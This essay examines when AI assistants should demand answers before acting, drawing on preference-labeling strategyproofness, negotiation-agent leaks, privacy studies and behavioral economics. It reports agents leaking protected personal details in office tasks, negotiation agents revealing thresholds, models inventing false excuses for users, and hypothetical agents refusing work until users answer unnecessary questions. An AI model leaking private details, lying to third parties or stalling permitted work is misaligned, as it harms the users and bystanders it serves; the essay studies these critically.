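Three managers share an assistant that writes their reports. They want reports of 2, 4 and 9 pages, and the assistant uses the average of their answers, which is 5 if they are truthful. The third manager can raise the average to the 9 pages she wants by asking for 21. The others can exaggerate too, and the assistant will learn less and less about what anyone prefers.

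The same problem can arise in preference training, in which people called labelers compare an AI system's outputs and developers train the system on their choices. A labeler who wants the system to favor her views could report stronger or different preferences than she has. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines what it would take to remove this incentive. Let Jᵢ be the value of the trained system to labeler i. A training method is strategyproof if, whatever the other labelers report,

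Jᵢ(her truthful data) ≥ Jᵢ(any other data she could submit)

on average over the randomness in the labels. A weaker version allows her to gain a small amount, ε, by misreporting.

Unlike the managers' average, the median, or middle answer, passes this test. With truthful answers the median is 4 pages. If the third manager asks for 21 pages instead of 9, the median is still 4. If she asks for fewer than 4, the reports get shorter, which she likes even less. The second manager already gets what he wants. The first can change the result only by making the reports longer, which he doesn't want, so nobody gains by lying.

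Using the median to get honest answers has a drawback, because it ignores how far the other managers' answers are from it. The reports would stay at 4 pages even if the third manager needed 40. The argument for honesty also assumes that each manager cares about a single quantity and wants it as close as possible to their ideal. Preferences about an AI system's behavior rarely reduce to one number.

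Here too the motive is an inference, because the definition describes what a labeler could gain by misreporting, not whether labelers do it. It does show why demanding clarification may fail when there are several principals. Even if the assistant refuses to write anything until all three managers answer, the third can still say 21.

### A maximum price before the search

To see when a user should answer an agent truthfully, suppose she asks it to find her a used bicycle, and it won't start searching until she names her maximum price. The right bicycle is worth $400 to her.

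If the agent only searches listings with fixed prices, a true answer helps. It ignores bicycles above $400 and finds a suitable one for $320, which leaves her $80 better off. The seller never learns her limit and couldn't use it to raise a fixed price.

Now suppose the agent also haggles. It finds a seller who is asking $380 but would take as little as $310, and the agent and seller would normally settle at $340. If the agent reveals that she would pay up to $400, the seller withdraws the $380 offer and holds out for $400, so she gains nothing from the purchase.

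She could lie and say that her maximum is $300, or she could give a true but less complete answer: "Buy anything suitable up to $300. If it costs more, show it to me and ask first." The table shows her gain under each answer, not counting her time.

| Answer | Fixed price of $320 | Haggling, no leak | Haggling, answer leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My maximum is $400" | $80 | $60 | $0 |
| "My maximum is $300" | $0 | $0 | $0 |
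| "Up to $300, then ask me" | $80 | $60 | $60 |

If she lies, she loses both bicycles, because the agent discards them without telling her. The same lie could work on another seller who would accept $280, which is why buyers are tempted to understate what they would pay. An answer that reveals less keeps both bicycles available but requires one more question.

Whether that question is worth her time depends on how likely the agent is to leak. If answering it takes time worth $5 to her, the lesser answer is better for haggling when the chance of a $60 loss is more than about 8%. Leak rates in Liu's test ranged from 2% to 80%, which would put her expected loss between $1.20 and $48. At the 2% rate, she should tell the truth. These losses assume a seller that always exploits the leak, and the sellers in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment mostly failed to.

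Liu's simulated principals give their agents a similar rule, with one threshold for deals that the agent may accept alone and another that it must never cross. But Liu's agents know both figures and can leak both, whereas the user here keeps $400 to herself until she sees an actual offer. The $300 threshold can still leak, and a seller willing to take $250 would then have no reason to go below $300. Liu's agents revealed their threshold for accepting alone in 0% to 20% of negotiations, depending on the model.

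If the provider earns a commission, the agent may steer her toward a $390 bicycle even if it never haggles. In that case, asking for a table of every suitable bicycle with its price is more useful than setting a lower threshold.

An agent that accepts only a single figure rules out these lesser answers. If she distrusts the agent, she may type $300 to get past the question, and its search will then find neither bicycle.

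## What if the information is private or not the person's to give?

The bicycle buyer's silence is strategic. She would state her maximum price if she could be sure that no seller would use it against her, as when the price is fixed. Other people stay silent for reasons unrelated to price. A hotel guest may refuse to tell a booking assistant her religion even after the hotel promises her the same room at the same rate, because she thinks it is none of the hotel's business.

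The condition for disclosure, sG − R > c, omits what a person loses simply because somebody else knows the fact. If we call that loss p, she discloses only if sG − R − p > c. A loyal agent and a fixed price can reduce R to zero, but they don't change p.

Strategic and privacy motives are often mixed. Someone might hide her depression from an assistant because she fears that an insurer could later see the record and offer her worse terms, much as the athlete hid his injury. One way to separate the motives is to ask whether she would answer if she were guaranteed that nobody would treat her worse for it. If she would, her silence was strategic; otherwise, she was guarding her privacy.

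### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that people should gather and share information according to the norms of the setting it belongs to. For example, a patient tells her surgeon that she takes antidepressants, on the understanding that only the people treating her will know. If the surgeon tells her employer, he breaks that understanding, even though the information is true and she gave it willingly.

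*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists the five things that describe a flow of information in this theory: the kind of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the "transmission principle," meaning the terms on which the information moves. Changing any one of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. For example, a company may need a postal address to arrange a delivery but not to answer a product-support request (*The Claws in Plain Sight*, 2026). The theory therefore doesn't sort facts into private and public.

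*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) treats sharing as appropriate only if the context calls for the information and the person asking has a legitimate role in that context. An HR officer who handles sick leave may ask for a doctor's note, but she has no reason to ask for one while organizing the office party.

AI assistants don't fit this scheme well because people use the same one for medical questions, office work and dinner plans. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants. One participant had set up separate personas for nutrition and mental health in a single assistant. When this participant asked where to have dinner with a friend, without using either persona, the assistant objected that a suggestion didn't fit their diet.

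### Secrets that belong to someone else

Sometimes a person is not allowed to answer, even if she would like to. A lawyer must keep her client's secrets, an employee may know of plans that his employer has not announced, and someone may know something a friend told her in confidence. Nissenbaum (2007) cites the confidentiality rules of law and medicine as examples of the norms she has in mind.

In these cases the loss p falls on someone other than the person answering. Suppose an assistant won't draft a settlement letter until the lawyer explains why her client wants to settle quickly. The reason is that the client is running out of cash. The draft would save the lawyer $200 worth of time. There is a 1% chance that the other side will learn the reason, and if it does, it will offer $50,000 less. The client's expected loss is therefore $500, but a lawyer who counts only her own costs will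 answer.

The penalty for silence then causes harm because it has worked as designed. The miller in *Hadley* could give away only his own secret, but the lawyer's answer would give away her client's. She would need her client's permission even if the chance of a leak were one in a thousand and the expected loss only $50.

Telling the assistant may itself be a breach, even if nobody else sees the conversation. In *Munir v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an immigration case in the UK's Upper Tribunal, a solicitor admitted putting client documents into ChatGPT. According to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*, the judge said this places the information "on the internet in the public domain," which breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege. She added that lawyers who do this must report themselves to their regulator,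 but that lawyers could use closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot for tasks like summarizing.

The judge's sentence is hard to take literally, since strangers can't normally read what a lawyer types into ChatGPT. In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, the barrister Peter Fields argues that lawyers should read the ruling differently in light of what actually happens to an uploaded document. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the judge's remarks did not decide the appeal. But a lawyer facing a demand for clarification has to act before anyone settles the point, and the cautious course is to say nothing.

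### What people tell assistants and what they leave out

Many of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed told an assistant what they needed without naming their condition. Asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six of the twelve first described an instruction, such as avoiding stray punctuation because they used a screen reader. One participant mentioned an anxiety disorder when asking for feedback on their writing but not when formatting a bibliography. Participants named a diagnosis mainly for medical tasks, or when they expected it to save them a list of explanations.

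Another participant had told ChatGPT about their wheelchair but never named their condition, because no task had required it. They said they would have named it if asked. A demand for this information would therefore have gotten an honest answer that the assistant didn't need.

Others disguise what they say. In August and September 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support (*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, 2025), so the interviews describe older products. Ten participants withheld or disguised personal details, or took technical precautions. One asked for a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book, then discussed her own problems through that character. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, describes a user who pretended to be the therapist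 of someone with the same troubles. Both people got advice without saying the problem was theirs, which suggests the advice depended on the problem, not on whose it was.

Other evidence suggests that many people do share private information with chatbots. Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, of whom 47% said they discussed health or wellness with it, 35% personal finances and 27% their mental health. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which examined users' conversations, found that disclosing personal data was not rare and that, over time, more participants shared more types of it. Conversation logs don't show what people chose to leave out, though, so they are better evidence of disclosure than of withholding.

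### Consent, misunderstanding or indifference?

People who disclose freely probably still mind doing so. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% of respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Asked to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to let a chatbot read their email in exchange for more personal answers, they averaged 17. Offering a premium subscription worth $200 a month raised this only to 25. The offers were hypothetical, and people might accept a real one more readily, but indifferent people would not have scored so low.

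Misunderstanding explains part of it. Seven of the 21 people whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed wrongly believed that HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, protected what they told a chatbot, and 17 had only a vague idea of how the company stored or used it. Yet Tran's respondents on average doubted that their chats would stay private, and many discussed their health anyway. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, also found that knowing more about companies' data practices did not reliably make users more worried or careful.

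Some people do seem to consent. Five of Kwesi's 21 participants hoped that their data would improve the technology for others. But five had taken no precautions because they thought precautions were pointless, and about half of the 21 had found professional care too expensive or otherwise inaccessible. Agreeing to disclose something is weaker evidence of consent when the alternative is no help. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, also rejects the assumption that people can understand every relevant fact when they make such a choice.

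A fourth explanation is that people are busy with the task and don't think about privacy. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students work through emails, contracts and complaints with a simulated ChatGPT. The students did not know the study was about privacy, and in the first session eight showed no sign of considering it. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send details such as names or Social Security numbers, and offered to disguise them. Nine students tried to send such details. Three disguised everything the panel flagged, five disguised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged.

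The study is small, and the students handled documents the researchers had supplied, not their own secrets. Still, a single reminder changed what most of them did, which fits inattention better than indifference. The study also gives little reason to rely on users to protect other people's information. One student admitted she was more careful with her own contact details than with someone else's.

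None of this evidence covers an assistant that won't work without an answer, because the people in these studies chose what to mention. One of Taheri's participants remarked that other people ask about the participant's disability but the assistant doesn't, so it has only the information the participant volunteered.

### Rescheduling a week of meetings

A manager tells her AI assistant to move this week's meetings, but it won't change the calendar until she gives a reason. She is having surgery on Tuesday and will be unavailable until Friday.

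The assistant needs only the second fact. It would move the same meetings to the same days whether she were going to a funeral, interviewing for another job or working on a client's secret takeover. The table compares the question the assistant asked with others it could have asked.

| Question | Would the answer change the schedule? | What a true answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| "Why are you away?" | No, once it knows the dates | The surgery |
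| "When are you available again?" | Yes | That she is away until Friday |
| "Could you join any of these by phone?" | Yes | Whether she can take calls |
| "May a colleague run any of them for you?" | Yes | Almost nothing about her |

In general, the assistant should ask for the least revealing fact that would change what it does. Before asking a question, it can imagine two different answers. If it would do the same thing after either one, it should drop the question. If several of the remaining questions would settle the matter, it should choose the one whose answer reveals least. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) applies a similar idea to what users type. Its algorithm starts from the least revealing version of a prompt and adds detail only until the response is useful.

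What the assistant should ask depends on the task. If the manager wants help with an insurance claim for the operation, the assistant has reason to ask for the diagnosis because it affects what the claim should say. The assistant should also consider what its questions reveal together. If it learns that she can't eat after midnight, drive home or lift a suitcase, it can infer that she is having surgery without asking.

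Leaving out the cause can also deprive her of useful advice, since an assistant told about the surgery might warn her that Friday is optimistic. She can give the reason if she wants that kind of advice, but naming a condition doesn't guarantee that the assistant will draw the right conclusions from it. One of Taheri's participants, who cannot stand, had told an assistant that they had spinal muscular atrophy, and it still warned them not to stand up too quickly after taking a medication. Stating the limitation directly, as "I can't stand," would have left the assistant less to infer.

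The manager has another reason to keep the surgery to herself: the assistant will be writing to her colleagues. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents pass on more than a task requires. The researchers gave 12 combinations of AI model and agent software 936 office tasks, using invented data in applications such as Gmail, Slack and a calendar. The agents could complete every task without revealing any facts the researchers had marked as protected. In one task, an HR employee asked for an update on a job candidate, and the agent sent the hiring manager details from the candidate's background check.

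On a single attempt, the agents leaked at least one protected fact in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks. They were fairly careful with obvious secrets, leaking 17% of credit card details on average, but they leaked 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. They leaked more from the calendar than from any other application.

The researchers worded the instructions to tempt agents into saying too much and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked information, so these rates don't represent ordinary office work. The differences between kinds of information are more useful here. They suggest that an agent may protect a card number but pass on everyday details that explain someone's absence.

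The assistant must still tell the colleagues something. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that answered messages for users with something to hide, such as a job interview behind a request for time off. The models left the reason out, gave a vaguer one or invented a false one. A simulated recipient then asked two follow-up questions, and another AI tried to guess the secret. On a scale where 1 means the AI guessed everything, leakage across the seven models averaged 0.16 when they left the reason out, 0.22 when they invented one, 0.24 when they were vague and 0.29 when they had no instruction to protect the secret.

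Xiao and colleagues nevertheless rank the invented reason first, because their overall score also measures how well the reply achieves the user's goal and satisfies the recipient. The score doesn't penalize the lie, and the conversations ended after six messages, too soon for anyone to discover it. If the assistant tells the manager's colleagues that she is at a wedding, she will have to keep up the story when they ask about it on Friday. The true reply "She is unavailable until Friday" leaked less in tests of this kind.

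## What if the person has not yet formed the preference?

The manager knew why she would be away, and the miller knew that his mill had stopped. A penalty for silence can't work the same way on someone who has not yet formed a preference.

In the most extreme case, neither party foresees the contingency. Ayres and Gertner pointed out in footnote 34 of their 1989 article that the default for it then cannot affect what the parties do. Suppose a bakery and its flour supplier have never imagined that the government might ban a pesticide the supplier's farmers depend on. However harsh the default for a ban is, the two firms will sign the same contract. But Ayres and Gertner added that parties who can't list the surprises may still know that surprises happen, and may choose a flexible term for that reason. The bakery could ask for a clause that reopens the price whenever the supplier's costs rise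 by half, whatever the cause.

Unlike a legal default, a clarification demand puts the question to the person. The bakery may first hear about the default for pesticide bans from a judge. But someone who has never wondered whether her website should have a Welsh version starts wondering as soon as an agent asks. Asking therefore makes people aware of any question the agent has thought of, but they may still have no view on it.

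### Four ways to have no answer

Suppose a physiotherapist asks an AI agent to build a website for her new clinic. The agent won't start until she gives it a color scheme. She doesn't have one, and there are several possible reasons.

- She never thought about it. The lease and the equipment have taken all her time, and a minute's thought may or may not give her a view.
- She has thought about it, and finds neither blue nor green better.
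- She can judge only on seeing a result. She would know within seconds whether a page looked right, but she can't picture a page from the word "blue."
- She wants someone else to decide.

Finding neither option better can mean that she is indifferent or that she hasn't managed to rank them. The agent can tell which by slightly improving one option. If she is indifferent, she will take blue as soon as the agent offers to finish the blue site a day earlier. If that offer doesn't settle the choice, and the same offer for green wouldn't either, she hasn't ranked them. People torn between two careers are often in this position, and an extra $500 a year in one of them doesn't help them decide. If the agent demands an answer, she will choose arbitrarily in both cases. That does no harm if she is indifferent, but if she hasn't ranked the colors, she may later find a reason to prefer the one she didn't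 name.

If she wants someone else to decide, she does have a preference, though it isn't about color. She may have hired an agent partly to stop making decisions like this one. "You choose" is then a true answer that the agent can act on, and she will probably stand by it when she sees the site. If the agent asks again, it is ignoring the only instruction she has given on the subject.

### Prices and choices that disagree

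When she does answer, her answer may come from how the agent asked. Psychologists have studied this effect for more than fifty years, and some of the clearest evidence is about gambling.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

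A student who prefers one bet should also charge more for it. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Carelessness would have produced contradictions in both directions, yet 144 students never chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet. The students weren't indifferent either, since they rated the strength of their preferences at an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). Their ratings were about as high for the choices they later contradicted as for the others.

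Lichtenstein and Slovic explained this by proposing that people work out prices and choices differently. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win, here $16, and adjusts it downward for the bad odds and the possible loss. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize doesn't dominate it. A second experiment with 49 pairs supported the explanation. More students chose the safe bet when the long shot carried a larger possible loss, but the prices were unaffected. A relatively larger prize on the long shot raised its price without affecting the choices.

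In the third experiment, 14 students played for up to $8 of real money on a roulette wheel. The experimenter took them through every question three times, reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. They still chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 32% of cases, and made the opposite contradiction in 5%. The first figure was about 43% when the money was imaginary, so real money and the careful questioning may have helped a little, though 14 students are too few to be sure. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe a replication that found the same pattern among casino patrons.

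If these students had told an agent which bet to buy, their instructions would have depended on whether the agent asked "Which do you want?" or "What is each worth to you?" Both answers would have been sincere. But Lichtenstein and Slovic designed the pairs to bring out this conflict, and the two bets in each pair had nearly the same average payoff. If the long shot had paid $160, few people would have hesitated. The experiments are therefore evidence about close calls, where a wrong answer often makes little difference.

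### Consistent answers built on an arbitrary number

A question can also supply the answer more directly, by mentioning a number. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 MBA students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, students wrote down whether they would buy it for the dollar amount given by the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase.

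The digits obviously had nothing to do with the products, but students whose numbers were above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the rest, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the fifth of the class with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average, while the fifth with the lowest numbers would pay $16.

Nearly all the students agreed on which products they liked more, even though they didn't know what the products were worth to them in dollars. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and nearly all valued the better wine above the ordinary one.

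Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often have a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact one. Suppose a woman would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine, and a shop asks whether she would pay $25. Her range allows either answer, and she says yes for no particular reason. She then treats that answer as a precedent. When the shop offers her a better bottle, she reasons that it must be worth more than $25, and her later answers are consistent with the first. Together, her answers look as though they came from a stable preference, even though the first was arbitrary.

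An agent that checks a principal's answer by asking follow-up questions would catch a typing error but not an arbitrary first answer, because the principal will try to keep her later answers consistent with it.

### How a legal default changes what people want

Economic theories of contract usually assume that a default rule affects which terms parties write down but not which terms they prefer. On this assumption, a shipper who wants full cover wants it equally whether or not it is the default. Korobkin (1998), in *The Status Quo Bias and Contract Default Rules*, found that both sides of the dispute between majoritarian and penalty defaults make this assumption, and tested it on 151 first-year law students at the University of Illinois.

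The students played lawyers for NextDay, an imaginary courier negotiating a contract with a mail-order company. One scenario used the issue in *Hadley*, which was whether NextDay should pay for every loss that a late package causes or only for foreseeable losses. The students learned that full liability would very probably cost NextDay between $0 and $10 more per package.

Korobkin told 26 students that the law limited NextDay's liability to foreseeable losses, and asked for the smallest price increase NextDay should accept for taking on full liability. Their average answer was $6.96 per package. He told another 28 that the law imposed full liability, and asked for the largest discount NextDay should offer to escape it. Their average was $4.46. Both groups were valuing the same limit on liability, but the students who started with it valued it over 50% more.

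People who bargain often ask for more than they would accept and offer less than they would pay, so Korobkin told the students to state their true limits and said they would try to negotiate something better. In another scenario he asked for both an opening offer and a limit, and only four students gave answers showing they had confused the two.

He also calculated that, even though replacing the default cost nothing, students paired with opponents who had the same bias would replace it in just under 30% of negotiations. Without the bias, they would replace it in about 50%.

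The gap was wider in a scenario about events that make delivery impossible. Students whose default excused NextDay then wanted at least $302,000 to give up the excuse, while those without the excuse would pay at most $78,000 to get it. The whole contract would earn NextDay about $400,000 a year in profit. The two groups may have differed by a factor of nearly four because Korobkin gave no estimate this time of what the term might cost, so the students had little except the default to base a figure on.

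The third scenario was about who pays the lawyers if the parties go to court. Here it isn't obvious which rule is better for a courier, so the default could affect which rule the students wanted as well as how much they wanted it.

| What Korobkin told the students | Preferred that each side pay its own lawyers | Preferred that the loser pay for both |
|---|---|---|
| By default, each side pays its own (17 students) | 59% | 41% |
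| By default, the loser pays (18 students) | 28% | 72% |
| No default, the contract must name one rule (17 students) | 65% | 35% |

The last row resembles a clarification demand, because the students had to name a rule without a default to fall back on. They answered much like the students who were told that each side pays its own lawyers by default. Korobkin finds this unsurprising, since every American law student knows that this is the usual US rule. If he is right, the students who were given no official default relied on the one they already knew. But the groups are small, and the answers might have been similar anyway.

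An earlier experiment by the law professor Stewart Schwab, which Korobkin describes, found no reliable effect from the default. Students negotiated a labor agreement that could let management move work to non-union plants. When the default allowed such moves, 57% of the teams agreed to allow them, and when it prohibited them, 52% did. But Schwab gave each negotiator a sheet showing how many points every term was worth, so his students didn't have to form their own preferences. Korobkin's students had to decide for themselves what a term was worth. The contrast suggests that defaults most influence people who don't yet know what they want, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

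Korobkin concluded that penalty defaults are less useful than theorists had supposed, because a party that comes to value the default term will ask more to give it up. He preferred defaults that courts tailor to the parties, or a rule under which courts refuse to enforce a contract unless it expressly addresses certain contingencies. The second proposal is close to the zero-quantity rule. It has the advantage of not suggesting a term, but it still forces an answer from parties who may not have one.

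His evidence is limited because it comes from law students who filled in a 15-minute survey about a client's money. A courier with years of claims data would have a firmer idea of what liability costs. Car insurance provides some evidence from real purchases. In the 1980s, New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between a cheaper policy with limited rights to sue and a more expensive one with broader rights. New Jersey made the limited policy the default, Pennsylvania made the broader one the default, and large majorities in each state ended up with the default. Some of those drivers may just never have filled in the form.

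Sunstein (2002), in *Switching the Default Rule*, reports a similar effect for vacation time in a survey of law students. He argues that if people come to prefer whichever term the law gives them, either default can be efficient, which is awkward for anyone trying to choose the efficient one. An agent that judges its first guess by whether the user is happy with it afterwards would have the same problem, because the user might come to prefer whichever guess it made.

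### Preferences that depend on the experience

The MBA students could at least look at the keyboard, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argued in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that with some choices, a person can't know what she would think of the result until she has lived through it.

Paul imagines that you have a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say it is wonderful, but they add that no human could understand what it is like. Standard decision theory tells you to put a value on each outcome, multiply it by the outcome's probability and choose the option with the highest total. Paul argues that you can't do this because you have no way of knowing how being a vampire would feel to you. Becoming one would also change what you care about. The idea of drinking blood might disgust you now, but you might enjoy it later, and it is unclear which preference should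 decide.

Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. Other parents can say how happy they are, but she thinks that people who rely only on those reports are no longer choosing from their own point of view. She suggests choosing based on whether you want to find out what the new life is like and who you would become.

One reply is that a person can treat her future reaction as another unknown. If seven in ten people like her are glad they had children, she can put the chance that she will be glad at about 70% and use that figure in her decision. This may well let decision theory handle the choice. But an agent that demanded to know how much she values parenthood would still get only a forecast, because she has not yet formed the preference.

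The color of a website won't change who the physiotherapist is, so only the milder part of Paul's argument applies to her. She will learn something about her own reaction from seeing the page that she wouldn't learn from thinking about it.

Shreya Shankar and colleagues observed something similar in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), when nine practitioners used a tool for testing the output of language models. Grading the outputs led the practitioners to change their grading criteria. They added new criteria when they met failures they hadn't imagined, and they reinterpreted old ones to fit what they were seeing. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" and concluded that people cannot settle all such criteria before they look at any outputs. The models in the study are now outdated, and newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes that prompted the revisions. But people's difficulty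 in describing good work before they have seen any probably doesn't depend much on the model.

The practitioners may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or the first outputs may have influenced their preferences, as the social security numbers influenced those of the MBA students. Observing nine people using one tool can't show which happened. A better test would show one group a blue page first and another group a green one, then show both groups many more pages. If the two groups ended up with the same criteria, seeing the pages would have helped them discover a preference. If each group favored the color it saw first, the order of the pages would have created the preference.

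### Can practice uncover a preference?

The economist Charles Plott thought that people have stable preferences but need practice to find them. He called this the "discovered preference hypothesis" in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden (2024) summarizes it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, people are open to many kinds of bias in unfamiliar tasks, but with enough practice, and enough at stake, they come to make considered choices that reflect what they really prefer. On this view, the MBA students gave arbitrary prices because they weren't used to pricing keyboards.

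The evidence for this is mixed. Sugden and three colleagues tested it around 2000 and found that people often kept violating the standard theory of choice under risk after repeated practice for real money. Ariely and colleagues played a 30-second, high-pitched tone to 132 people, mostly MIT students, and asked some whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine further rounds, everyone named the payment they would need to hear the tone for various lengths of time. The 50-cent group wanted 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group wanted 40. They had all just heard the noise, so they knew what they were pricing, and more experience of it did not reduce the influence of the first number.

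However, nearly all the MBA students ranked the keyboard above the trackball, whatever their social security number. That looks like a stable preference, and they didn't need practice to find it. People seem to be more consistent when they compare things than when they put a figure on one of them, as long as the comparison isn't close.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman criticized Plott's hypothesis but didn't think all answers were equally good. In a 2015 email that Sugden reproduces, he recalled asking people about a lost theater ticket. Many say they wouldn't buy a replacement, although they would still buy a ticket after losing the same amount in cash. People who heard the ticket question first often switched to buying when they reached the cash question. People who heard the cash question first still said they would buy when asked about the lost ticket. Kahneman inferred that people saw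 the cash version as a better guide to what they wanted.

Kahneman had also asked people to choose between medical programs, describing the same programs first by lives saved and then by lives lost. Those who discovered that their answers conflicted were dumbfounded, and neither answer seemed to them more like their own. "Preference is gone," he wrote. He called both observations informal. Sugden is more skeptical that people have a "true self" that could settle such conflicts. Still, the two cases show what it would mean for an answer to survive: the person keeps her answer after seeing what she would have said to a different version of the question.

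Plott's hypothesis best supports questioning people who have made the same decision many times. A bakery that orders flour every month has had many chances to learn how much it needs. But such a customer can usually answer at once, so there is little need to force an answer. The hypothesis gives less support for questioning the physiotherapist, who will choose colors for a new clinic only once.

### When pressure makes someone think

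A demand can still be useful to someone who hasn't formed a view but can easily form one. Suppose the agent asks the physiotherapist whether patients should be able to book online. She had never considered it, but she knows that her receptionist works only in the mornings and that many patients will call after work. Ten seconds later she says yes. The preference is new, but she based it on facts she already knew and would have reached it however the agent had worded the question.

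Asking her about the color scheme can save or waste her time, depending on whether she can picture a page before seeing it. The table shows her total time in minutes under each assumption, using illustrative numbers. If the agent chooses the colors, she later spends an average of 40 minutes getting them changed. Typing "blue" to get past the question takes 1 minute but leads to an average of 50 minutes of changes, because the agent knows more than she does about readable pages but builds everything around her answer. If she spends 15 minutes thinking first, the changes drop to 10 minutes if she is good at picturing a page, but stay at 40 if she can judge a page only by seeing it.

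| | She can picture the page | She can judge only on seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses | 40 | 40 |
| She types "blue" | 51 | 51 |
| She thinks first, then answers | 25 | 65 |

If she can picture the page, thinking is her best option. She might still skip an optional question because she wrongly expects that the colors won't matter. A demand then saves her 15 minutes by making her stop and think.

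If she can't judge without seeing a page, the same demand prevents her from letting the agent choose, which was her best option, so she types "blue" and loses 11 minutes.

Let t be the time it takes to think, F the time she will spend on changes after a quick answer, and F′ the time she will spend on them after a considered one. Once she has to answer, she thinks first only if

t + F′ < F

A harsher penalty for staying silent can move the person to answer, but it can't make the answer a considered one. If the agent threatened to abandon the whole project, she would still type "blue" in the right-hand column without having thought about it.

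A deadline can even make the answer worse. If the clinic opens on Monday and she has many other things to do, giving up 15 minutes to think may be as hard for her as giving up 45 would be in a normal week. The figure for thinking in the left-hand column is then 55 minutes, and she types "blue" there too.

Unlike the carrier in *Hadley*, an agent that works only for the physiotherapist doesn't need the answer for itself. Pressing her to answer can benefit only her, and she can already choose to think about colors if she believes it is worth her time. So the case for demanding an answer depends on her underestimating how much the colors matter. If she does, the agent could tell her why they matter, for example that the printer will use the same colors for the sign and the appointment cards.

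Suppose the agent demands an answer instead, and she types "blue." The agent records that the client has specified blue and chooses blue buttons and a blue logo. A week later, it uses the same blue for the appointment cards without asking. When she sees the home page, it reminds her of a hospital corridor, and she wants something warmer.

She hadn't lied to the agent, but she had no preference for her answer to reflect, and she didn't endorse the answer once she saw the result. It was specific enough to act on, which was the only one of the three requirements the agent could check when she typed it. If the agent had picked blue itself, it would have recognized the choice as a guess.

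## What happens when AI systems ask and users cannot or will not answer?

The physiotherapist typed "blue" because the agent wouldn't start without an answer. Most AI models would not have asked her in the first place.

For *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two annotators compared 100 vague requests with the complete versions, and each judged that an assistant should ask something before answering in at least 96% of cases. Without an instruction to ask, Qwen3.5-27B did so about 2% of the time. The annotators could see what was missing and the model couldn't, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models typically answered ambiguous questions more than 95% of the time, and even the Claude models, which asked for clarification the most, did so at most about 5% of the time. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that ten models also asked too little in longer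 conversations.

Developers can train models to ask more. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents tasks with gaps that they discover only as they work, and scores them on how many gaps they ask about and how many of their questions were worth asking. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on a version of that score asked better questions and completed more tasks.

### When somebody has the answer

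Asking helps a lot when the user knows the answer and is willing to give it. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues showed this in *Ambig-SWE* (2025) with 500 real bug reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GPT-4o shortened each report, mostly by cutting code and error messages. Coding agents then tried to fix the bug using the full report, the short one, or the short one with a chance to question a simulated user.

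GPT-4o also simulated the user. It had the full report and the names of the files that needed changing. If an agent asked for anything else, it replied that it didn't have that information. Asking questions raised the share of faults that agents fixed by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues had to order the agents to ask questions, because otherwise they rarely did. This differs from a clarification demand because the user did not have to answer, and the agent carried on either way. The gains may also be smaller in practice, because the vague reports people write contain more technical detail than GPT-4o's summaries.

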